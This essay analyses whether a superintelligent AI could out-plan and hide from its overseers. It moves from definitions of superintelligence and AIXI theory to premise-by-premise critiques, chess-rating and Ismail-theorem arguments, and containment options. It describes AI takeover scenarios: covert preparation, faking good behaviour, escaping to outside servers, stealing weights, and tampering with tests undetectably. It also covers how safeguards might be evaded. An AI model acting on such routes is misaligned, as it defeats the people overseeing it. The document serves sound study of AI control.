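# Whether a superintelligent AI could outsmart its overseers and hide, and what "superintelligence" does and does not imply

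## What "superintelligence" means

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of ability at which a system far surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The term is used mostly about artificial intelligence, and people have wondered whether such a system could be kept in check for about as long as they have discussed building one. People often argue that a superintelligent AI would out-plan its overseers and could conceal what it is, or even that it exists. A common reply is that being far smarter than people does not mean knowing everything or being able to do everything, so the overseers may still have a chance.

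The argument has a strong and a weak version, which are easy to confuse. The strong version is that a superintelligence could always out-plan its overseers, whatever they do. Overseers are the people who watch, test and can stop an AI system, together with the tools they use. The weak version is that a superintelligence would out-plan them often enough to be dangerous. Finding one arrangement that a superintelligence could not get around would disprove the strong version but do little to the weak one, because even if overseers stop nine attempts in ten, the tenth may be catastrophic.

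Both claims also depend on how far a system must surpass people to count as superintelligent, and the definitions differ a good deal on that.

### From the cleverest person to whole organisations

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

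The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field. Bostrom counts social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. They can do things that no individual can, but they do worse than a single brain at some things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

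In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom kept the core of this idea, an intellect that greatly outdoes people in virtually all domains of interest, and distinguished three forms of it, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. For example, a human brain copied in software and run at a thousand times its normal rate would get through a year of thought in under nine hours, and the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, such as a million copies of one AI system that divide a research programme among themselves. It does best on work that splits into parallel parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better. Existing companies don't qualify, because Bostrom requires the whole to vastly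 outstrip any present cognitive system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, though it is not necessarily any faster. It would stand to people roughly as people stand to chimpanzees, which could not follow a proof in geometry however much time they had.

The distinction between quality and speed is not sharp. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any computation step by step, so one could describe a difference in quality as a very large difference in speed. But the person would often need many lifetimes to finish, and overseers have to act before an AI system does.

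Researchers at Google DeepMind have since changed the standard of comparison from the best individual to the best organisation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Superhuman skill in a single domain is not enough, so the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold do not qualify.

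They also compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, a group about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts spend ten years on one problem with the technology, education and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence reliably does better in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With twenty thousand experts, that means outdoing 200,000 person-years of work in about a year.

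The definition includes a date because human ability grows with human tools. Without one, the standard would keep rising, and in the extreme case a group of people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then handing it the task. Genewein and colleagues considered a still higher bar, on which a system is superintelligent once a large group of people working alongside it makes virtually no difference to the result. They decided against it, partly because readers tend to conclude that people would then be obsolete, even though people would still be needed to get anything they find worthwhile from the system.

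The choice between these definitions matters for oversight. A machine that meets Good's definition outperforms any single overseer, but a few thousand overseers working together might still match it. Hiring more people will not close the gap with a machine that meets DeepMind's definition. But real overseers would have the technology of their own day, including other AI systems, and we can't tell from a definition pegged to 2010 whether that would be enough.

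### A score for intelligence

All of these definitions compare a machine with people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would work for anything from a fly to a learning algorithm and would not depend on how clever people are. They started from an informal definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into mathematics piece by piece.

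In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is just a number; the agent responds with an action; and the cycle repeats. One of their examples is a game with two coins. Before each toss settles, the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Seemingly any game, problem or test fits this mould, and the score adds up how well the agent does in all of them:

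Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth. The score is an agent's average success across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more.

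Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all have an equal share. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next. The answer 58 is wrong on intelligence tests, and Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that using Occam's razor well is part of what people mean by intelligence.

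Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would rank below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. Deep Blue does superbly in one environment, which carries a tiny weight in the score, and fails in nearly all the others. It is uncertain where humans would rank, but Legg and Hutter suggest they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because human brains specialise in handling input from human senses.

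AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, is at the top of the scale. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in and gives each the weight 2^(−K). As observations arrive, it revises these weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Before each action, it considers all the futures that might follow and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Real systems can only approach this upper limit from below, because no computer could run the procedure. K is uncomputable, and even if K were known, the calculation over possible futures would be too large to carry out.

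A serious weakness of the score is that K depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the shortest program has to run. This hardly matters for measuring complexity, because changing the machine shifts K by no more than a constant. Legg and Hutter expected the effect on their score to be minor too, at least for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that there is no general guarantee that the effect is minor.

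The proof starts with any computable policy, however silly, and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives no reward ever again after the first departure from it. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has a very short description, so AIXI starts out assigning it a high probability. AIXI will then follow the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward from doing so. Because it never departs, it never sees evidence that departing would be safe, and its belief that departing would end all reward stays as strong as it was at the start. Measured with an ordinary reference machine, such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. There is also some reference machine on which doing nothing is very nearly the most intelligent policy.

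Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but they know of no successful criterion for a natural one, and they conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Later work has not changed that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that an AIXI with a bad starting belief may never settle on the best behaviour in its actual environment, although extra exploration can ease the problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights. The theory still gives a clear account of what "more intelligent" could mean for an arbitrary machine, and Genewein and colleagues use it as an aid to thinking about larger and larger classes of tasks. It does not provide a way to calculate how much more intelligent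 a particular system is than its overseers.

### What the word does not include

People on both sides of the dispute tend to load "superintelligence" with more than any of these definitions contain.

Having its own goals is one such addition. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward comes from outside the agent. A system that answered every question better than any research institute could, then sat idle until the next one, would meet DeepMind's definition. Training might well give a real system aims that nobody chose, but that would be a result of the training and would need separate evidence.

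Superintelligence does not imply hostility, and a system can be dangerous without being hostile. The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* repeats a standard argument that having resources, continuing to exist, and keeping the same goal help with almost any goal. A system with the job of keeping a factory running might block its own shutdown just because it couldn't do that job once shut down, without ill will towards anyone.

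The definition of superintelligence doesn't require consciousness either. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would have subjective experience, and Legg and Hutter consider consciousness only to the extent that it measurably affects performance. They discuss a machine, imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, that only looks up prepared answers in a gigantic table. If the table were large enough for the machine to do well in a huge range of environments, the machine would score as highly intelligent, whether or not it was conscious.

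Moral wisdom is a harder case, since Bostrom's 1998 definition does mention general wisdom. But a system can reason well about ethics without acting on its conclusions. Leike and Hutter show mathematically how little an agent's ability determines its aims. They describe a "twin sister" of the agent AIXI, for which every reward r is replaced with 1 − r. She pursues the worst possible outcomes as skillfully as AIXI pursues the best.

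An intelligent system can still make mistakes. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player has learned to say "Yes". On the thirteenth, unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says it. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer given what the player knows, and a less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might survive by luck. A superintelligence makes the choice most likely to succeed given its evidence, but that evidence can be misleading. An overseer could in principle exploit this by controlling what the system sees.

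Power over the physical world is also separate from intelligence. A system that designed a promising drug in an afternoon would still have to wait for cells to grow and for patients to get better or worse. *There are no free lunches* grants that getting and refining raw materials could be the main limit on a young superintelligence, because working with large objects is slow.

Omniscience means knowing every truth, including every future event. The two-coin game shows that a superintelligence need not be omniscient. If the coins are fair, the best possible player guesses "one head" and is right half the time. AIXI can do no better, because its observations don't contain the missing information. Omnipotence means being able to bring about anything that is logically possible. Leike and Hutter describe a computable environment they call hell, in which every agent, including AIXI, gets zero reward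 forever whatever it does. Genewein and colleagues state that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and list limits including the speed of light and the halting problem.

### Kelly's and Hoel's objections

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that the notion of superintelligence is confused because intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, rather than a single dimension. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less capable in other ways. Without a single scale, Kelly concludes, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

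The conclusion does not follow, because a ranking needs no common scale when one party is ahead on every scale. A hospital with better results than another in every department is the better hospital, however cardiology is weighed against obstetrics. Bostrom's and DeepMind's definitions both take this form, with "virtually all" in place of "every". The squirrel example shows that animals cannot be ranked this way. Whether a machine could surpass people in nearly everything is a separate question. Kelly predicts that artificial minds will exceed people in many dimensions but that no single one will do everything better. That prediction can turn out right or wrong, so the phrase has a meaning.

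Kelly has a strong case against measuring intelligence with a single number, though, and Leike and Hutter's theorem strengthens it. When two agents do better in different environments, their ranking by Legg-Hutter score depends on how the environments are weighted, and the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. If an AI system is better than people at mathematics but worse at planning, there may be no fact about which is smarter.

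Kelly also asks why the limit of intelligence should lie far above human level. He suggests that we may already be at or near the maximum, but gives no positive evidence for this. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of any mind that runs on a digital computer, which weigh against his suggestion. Its owners can speed it up, give it more working memory, copy it with everything it has learned, and let the copies share their experience directly. Those advantages would make even a system that thinks like a human more capable than any individual person.

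The neuroscientist Erik Hoel turned another of Kelly's remarks, "You cannot optimize every dimension", into a general principle. He argues that a mind has to get worse at one kind of problem to get better at another, so no mind can be best at everything, and a generalist will keep losing to specialists. He compares a superintelligence to an organism fitter than every other organism in every habitat, which can be defined but never built. The principle rests on David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorem, under which any method's advantage on one class of problems is offset by worse performance on the rest.

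The theorem holds for an equal average over all possible problems, which gives environments of pure noise the same weight as environments with patterns. Legg and Hutter point out that their score doesn't use an equal average. When simple, regular environments count for more, some agents are better overall than others.

Even so, Hoel is right that no mind is best at everything, and this holds for AIXI too. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged across environments under the chosen weights, but in any given environment some other agent may do better. For example, an environment could give zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever after any other first action. Many stupid agents would beat AIXI there. Genewein and colleagues add that a specialised algorithm may also beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, though this advantage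 disappears as the range of tasks gets broader. Even the theoretical maximum is therefore not best at everything, and none of the definitions requires a superintelligence to be. They require a large lead over people on nearly all tasks, which is compatible with any number of trade-offs.

Hoel can rule that out only by also assuming that trade-offs already limit intelligence at about the human level. *There are no free lunches* gives reasons to doubt this assumption. Many of the limits on human brains come from biology: heads have to fit through birth canals, brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and neurons much smaller than ours would misfire at random. Evolution also selected people for reproduction and for life in groups, so a machine could give up many human skills without losing anything useful for solving problems. People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at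 others, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Hoel's principle. All this makes it unlikely that the ceiling for machines is exactly at the human level, though the essay can't establish how high it is.

Hoel's point matters more against the strong claim than against the weak one. If specialists can beat generalists at narrow tasks, overseers might build a narrow tool, perhaps a detector for one kind of tampering, that even a superintelligence could not fool. The weak claim requires far less than being best at every task. *There are no free lunches* argues that an AI system becomes a threat once it far outdoes people at the tasks that matter for getting its way in the world, even if it is bad at irrelevant ones such as remembering acorns.

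### Where AI stands in late 2026

Present systems are extremely strong in mathematics and uneven elsewhere. In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues listed among AI's mathematical results a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. Their software examples include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafting fixes.

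The same researchers describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI, let alone superintelligence. They expect progress to remain uneven, so the first system to match the median person on every kind of task will already be far better on many of them. The weaknesses they name include continual learning from experience, tasks with a very long context, and robust planning, which is the ability a system would most need to out-plan an overseer.

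## The argument that it would out-plan its overseers, premise by premise

Current models still plan unreliably over long stretches. The argument that a superintelligence would out-plan its overseers is about a system without that weakness, and it has five premises:

1. Strategic planning is among the tasks at which the system is superior to its overseers.
2. The overseers' safeguards are products of inferior planning, so the system can find gaps that they missed.
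3. Planning decides the contest between the system and its overseers.
4. The system has enough access to the outside world, and enough time, to use the gaps it finds.
5. It has aims that its overseers would oppose.

If all five premises are true, the system achieves its goals and its overseers fail to stop it. The argument supports the strong claim if premises 2, 3 and 4 hold whatever the overseers do, and the weak claim if they hold only in many cases.

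Premise 5 is an assumption about the AI's goals, and it does not follow from superintelligence. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), treat the existence of a powerful AI with long-term goals as a separate hypothesis. They doubt that training on short tasks would produce such goals. They imagine an AI that is rewarded whenever the code it writes passes some tests, and that later writes the tests too. It could write one faulty test, lose the reward for that task, and then collect easy rewards on later ones. But its training rewarded each task separately, so it never learned to give up a reward now for more later.

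The usual reply is that training selects for behaviour, and very different aims can produce the same behaviour. Suppose developers discover that some systems tampered with their test results weeks earlier, and train the next version not to. This favours systems that don't tamper, but also systems that tamper only in ways nobody will ever discover, which requires thinking weeks ahead. The rest of the argument assumes that real training produces such aims, which is an empirical question.

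### Cognitive superpowers and the off switch

The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8* list six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world, which Bostrom called "cognitive superpowers" in *Superintelligence*. Strategising means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. Social manipulation would win the AI supporters and could persuade people to let it out of confinement. Hacking would get it hardware and money, technology research could give it weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity would pay for everything else. Through intelligence amplification, the AI could improve its own mind and so gain any of the other abilities it lacked at first.

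An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, including every other AI system available to people. A system with the strategising superpower therefore easily satisfies premise 1, and no overseer could catch up by hiring advisers or buying software. *The Problem* likewise defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including military ones, and it is hard to see how a system could do that without planning well.

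Premise 1 is thus close to true by definition, but that leaves open whether anyone could train such a planner. Barak and Edelman see an obstacle in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. When the reward comes only at the end of a long task, an untrained system rarely gets that far, so it has little to learn from. If each step has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through fifty steps. Chess programs avoid the problem because the rules allow few moves and the program can return to any position and try something else.

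By 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to train language models that carry out long programming tasks, so the obstacle is smaller than it looked then. But a plan to get past overseers may not allow as many retries as a programming task does.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI first improves itself until it has all the superpowers, and then prepares in secret, so its overseers are unaware of the contest for most of its duration. During this preparation, it makes a plan that should hold up over the long run, behaves well in front of people, and escapes their control if the plan requires it. It acts openly only after that, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

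Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), also give this as their main reason for thinking people could not simply switch the system off. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to wait until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might have code running elsewhere on the internet, have found refuge in a rogue state's data centre, or have worked out how to run smaller copies of itself on stolen computers.

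Their other reason is that companies are reluctant to turn off the most capable models, because these run in corporate data centres and bring in revenue. When companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they found reasons to dismiss each incident, either that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too contrived to count.

The commercial reason is a good reason to expect overseers to fail often, but it would protect a fairly stupid system just as well, and companies or governments could change their policy. The argument about early escape depends more on intelligence. It assumes that the system notices before its operators do that it can escape, which is likely if it understands their computers better than they do. Early escape is still not certain, because the operators can set limits in advance without knowing exactly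 when they will need them.

### What a lead is worth in chess

People who expect a superintelligence to win often point to chess. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose, and the gap between two ratings gives a forecast of the result:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the stronger player's lead in rating points. E is that player's expected score per game, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. If the players are level, E is 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, 10^(−D/400) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99, and a lead of 1,200 gives about 0.999.

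The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, says the highest chess rating a person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the best programs are above 3600. A lead of 718 points means an expected score of about 0.984 per game, so Carlsen at his peak could expect roughly three draws in a hundred games. A strong club player, rated about 1800, could expect the equivalent of one win in about 32,000 games.

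The formula never gives exactly 1, however large the lead. That alone doesn't refute the strong claim, because the formula is fitted to the results of reasonably close matches, and hardly anyone has played the tens of thousands of games needed to test it on huge gaps. But programs that dominate an opponent do lose sometimes. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish, another leading program. A commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* mentions chess puzzles with a couple of hundred forced moves, where people can see the solution but programs get lost in the side branches. Amateurs have also beaten superhuman Go programs by exploiting a blind spot.

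The stronger side's occasional losses matter more when there are more attempts. Suppose an AI plans worse than its overseers, by the equivalent of 400 rating points, and each attempt to get past them has a 9% chance of success. With ten independent attempts, it has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. So even an AI that is not superintelligent could get past its overseers often enough to be dangerous. But overseers who catch one attempt may shut the system down, so it may get only one. In that case a lead in planning ability matters a great deal, and a system 800 points ahead would have about a 99% chance of success.

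No rating measures skill at getting past overseers, though, and that contest differs from chess. Both chess players see the whole board and start with equal forces, which may not be true of an AI and its overseers, and a large enough handicap can cancel a lead in skill. The rules of chess also stay fixed during a game, whereas overseers can cut a system's internet connection partway through, and the system may find a way to act that nobody knew was possible.

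Chess is also zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. King's College London's *New research could reshape our understanding of AI* (2025) describes leading AI systems as mastering tasks of this kind, while in economics and politics both sides can typically gain or both can lose. If an AI can get much of what it wants by co-operating, it has less reason to risk a fight, even one it would probably win.

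### When there is no gap to find

Anyone who learns to block lines and avoid a few traps at noughts and crosses can draw every game, even against a superintelligence. This is a problem for premise 2 because it shows that a worse planner can design a safeguard without a gap.

*Advanced agent properties*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, calls a problem "rich" if more computing power keeps finding better solutions. Chess is rich in this sense, but noughts and crosses isn't, because a player can explore all of it. A problem also isn't rich if it has one good solution that no feasible search would reach and no partial solutions that lead towards it. Guessing a long random password is an example. A wrong guess gives no hint about how close it was, so a superintelligence would do hardly better than anyone else, provided the system has no other flaw.

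The overseers must also be able to carry out the safe strategy. In 2007, computer scientists proved that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, but people don't play perfectly, so the best programs still beat them. Similarly, a safeguard that would work if applied perfectly may fail when people make mistakes.

Arbital qualifies the noughts and crosses example by noting that human psychology is more complex than the simple game, so a player who wants to win could distract or bribe a human opponent. For the same reason, a safeguard with no gaps on paper may have one once a person has to operate it.

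Similar trouble arises with formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could protect many more systems this way. This would weaken premise 2, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Overseers could use a safeguard they weren't clever enough to design, as long as they could check the proof. But the proof covers only what the specification describes, and people may find it hard to say exactly what they want to prevent. If the proof assumes that the hardware works as intended, an attacker who finds a fault in the chip can get around the safeguard.

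Proponents of premise 2 can also point out that overseers will not know which moves are available. Arbital compares them to people in the tenth century trying to set an upper limit on the technology of the twentieth. Someone from the eleventh century who saw the blueprint for an air conditioner wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a room, because they wouldn't know the physics it relies on. This is a good reason for overseers never to feel sure that a safeguard is complete, but it doesn't show that every safeguard has a gap. Failing to imagine an attack is very little evidence of whether one exists. For stronger evidence, overseers need a proof, or a problem small enough to check completely, like noughts and crosses.

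### Does better planning win?

Barak and Edelman make the most detailed case against premise 3. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking and parts of science, but they think superior long-range planning adds little in an unpredictable world. Small uncertainties grow over time, so past a certain horizon the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Detailed weather models, for example, are very useful for the next few days but hardly improve on the seasonal average for a date months away. A plan that depends on a long sequence of moves and countermoves should lose its value in the same way.

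Barak and Edelman also argue that people would have the help of "short-term" AI systems, which produce work that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Their opponent would be a "long-term" AI, pursuing a strategy that nobody can evaluate until it has played out over years. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage, because most of the benefit of AI comes from the engineers, which both firms would have.

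As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army entrance test scores from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, and doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman say that if processing information were the key to leading a large organisation, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

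The Swedish figures are weak evidence for this. Companies choose executives for experience, contacts and many abilities that an army test doesn't measure. The scores also rise with the size of the company, from about 0.4 standard deviations in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest group, as we would expect if intelligence did help. And the comparison covers only the human range of intelligence, so we can't learn much from it about a planner that outdoes entire organisations.

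The point about unpredictability is stronger, but a planner doesn't need to foresee the distant future to prepare for it. Money, computers and new technology are useful in almost any future, and people have long accumulated such resources without knowing what would happen next. Defenders of the essay can answer that anyone can follow a rule as simple as "gather resources", but some follow it far better than others. A planner can also revise its plan whenever something unexpected happens, so it only has to be better than its overseers at choosing the next few steps.

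Getting past a safeguard may not require long-range planning. Breaking into a computer can take only hours, and Barak and Edelman list hacking among the fields where they expect AI to surpass people. They reply that the overseers would have equally good hacking tools to find and close the gaps first. As a reader commented under the essay, an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so justifying the essay's title would require ruling out every such strategy.

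The value of the overseers' tools then depends on whether the overseers can trust them. Barak and Edelman note that human–computer teams consistently beat computers at chess in the 1990s and 2000s. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would no longer contribute anything. If oversight goes the same way, people will rely on AI systems to judge other AI systems, and those judges might share the aims they are supposed to detect. Barak and Edelman's proposal works best where people can check the tools' output, as they can with a proof or a newly discovered security hole.

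The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a different objection to premise 3, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave people enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger earlier increase had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't control how the mouse lives.

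Davis is right that power doesn't rise in step with brain size. Much of people's power comes from language and writing, which let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, and early humans had very little of that power. But the stricter definitions of superintelligence require a system to outperform large organisations of experts at actual tasks, and those organisations already have centuries of accumulated knowledge. A machine that was large but not especially effective wouldn't qualify.

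So planning matters a great deal, but not in every contest. It helps most when the outcome depends on finding something quickly, such as a software flaw, and least when the outcome depends mainly on luck.

### Ismail's impossibility theorem

The economist Mehmet Ismail (2024), in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, gives a mathematical reason to doubt that any machine could beat a person at everything. His model covers zero-sum games and also "general-sum" games, in which both players can gain or lose together. King’s College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) sets out his four assumptions:

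- **Rationality:** the human player knows how to choose the best action.
- **Strategic unpredictability:** the machine can't predict what the human will do.
- **Access:** the human knows and understands the machine's strategy.
- **Superhuman machine:** the machine outperforms the human in all games, general-sum ones included.

Ismail proved that these can't all be true together, although any three of them can. A hiding game helps show why. A machine hides a copy of itself on one of two servers, and an overseer has time to search one. The overseer scores a point if it finds the copy, and otherwise the machine does. Because of access, the overseer knows how the machine chooses. If the machine favours one server, a rational overseer searches that one and wins more than half the time. If the machine tosses a fair coin, each side wins half the time. Either way the machine does no better than the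 overseer, so there is at least one game at which it is not superhuman.

Dropping any one assumption removes the contradiction. Without unpredictability, the machine can follow the rule "work out which server the overseer will search and use the other", and it can win every time even if the overseer knows the rule. Without rationality, the overseer might know that the machine favours the left server and search the right one anyway. Without access, a rational overseer may act on a false belief about which server the machine favours. If the machine doesn't have to be superhuman at every game, it can fail to win this one.

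The absence of a contradiction doesn't mean that the machine will always win. If its copy could be in either of two places, an overseer with no access at all can toss a coin to decide where to search and will find the copy half the time, however intelligent the machine is, as long as the machine can't see or influence the toss. But if there are ten thousand servers and time to search only one, a random search will succeed only once in ten thousand times.

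Ismail's theorem guarantees only that a machine falls short in some game, so the machine could still win every contest people care about. Real overseers also may not meet his conditions. They could hold a complete copy of a model's weights without understanding its strategy, just as anyone can read Stockfish's public code and still lose to it. Even if they understood the strategy, the best reply might take more calculation than people can manage. The theorem does suggest that overseers could benefit from studying how the system makes its decisions and keeping the details and timing of their checks out of its training data.

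### How much access and time it needs

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) compares a superintelligence's advantage over people to people's advantage over lions. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster, but people keep them in zoos. Alexander then raises the objection that a lone person among a pack of lions, with nothing to build tools from, would be killed. He answers that a superintelligence would have all of human civilisation to work with, including people it could persuade and computer networks it could enter.

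This answer assumes premise 4, because the overseers decide how much of civilisation the system can reach. They could seal it in a cave, cut it off from the internet, and let only trained security staff talk to it. Alexander grants that this might be safe, but says the system would be useless. If it offered a cure for cancer, people would have to mass-produce a chemical it had designed and inject it into millions of patients. If they refused, they would gain nothing from the system, and other teams would soon build their own superintelligences.

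Overseers have options between isolating an AI completely and giving it open access to the internet. They can choose to accept only the kinds of answers they can check, such as a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can verify. They can also refuse to let the AI carry out a plan until they understand it, whereas a chess player cannot block an opponent's move this way. Barak and Edelman recommend something similar for companies, where an AI adviser would have to explain how each decision would improve a measurable result. The drawback is that overseers must turn down good plans that nobody can explain to them. In chess, for example, the only explanation for sacrificing a queen may be an enormous tree of possible replies.

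Overseers can limit the system's time as well as its access by running it in short sessions and erasing its memory after each one. But a speed superintelligence could fit weeks of thought into an hour, so short sessions help mainly against plans that have to wait for something outside the computer, such as a delivery or a person's reply.

### "Always" and "often"

Premise 1 holds in every case, but only because the definition of superintelligence includes planning or comes close to including it. The strong claim needs premises 2, 3 and 4 to hold in every case too, and none of them does. Noughts and crosses has no gap to find, a coin toss can decide a contest regardless of planning, and a system sealed in a cave may never get enough access. Restricting the strong claim to systems useful enough to be worth running would not establish it, because checkable proofs are useful and nobody has shown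 that a system which produces only those could always get out.

These counterexamples don't refute the weak claim, which requires the premises to hold only some of the time. If premises 2, 3 and 4 each held independently in four cases out of five, all three would hold together in about half of all cases. That would be far too often for a system with aims its overseers oppose. Overseers have more direct control over premise 4 than over the other two, but every restriction they add makes the system less useful to them.

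## How far intelligence makes up for a weaker position

Restricting what an AI system can reach is like giving it a handicap in a game. The system thinks better than its overseers, but they start with the hardware, the power supply, the law and billions of people on their side. People have measured some contests of this kind, so how much of that advantage better thinking can offset is partly an empirical question.

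The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that fears of superintelligence conflate intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but far more power, because they have better technology. In their view, a very intelligent AI would likewise be weak until it gained money, machines or authority. They want safety work to focus on preventing that, for example by giving each system only the access its task requires.

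The distinction between intelligence and power is sound, but several of Bostrom's cognitive superpowers, such as hacking and social manipulation, are ways of turning intelligence into power. So the two sides mostly disagree about how much power an AI could gain from a given lead in intelligence, and how weak its starting position could be.

### Chess with pieces missing

Chess is a convenient place to measure how far skill makes up for a weaker position, because removing one of the stronger player's pieces weakens their position without affecting their skill. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and volunteers have trained versions of it to play with pieces missing. These versions avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated, which gives the opponent more chances to make mistakes.

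Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, a chess engine, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against seventeen club players and masters, despite starting each game without a rook. This was a strict test of chess players' decades-old belief that a master with an extra rook would beat anyone. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, mostly used real boards, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to twelve games running at once on a single graphics card.

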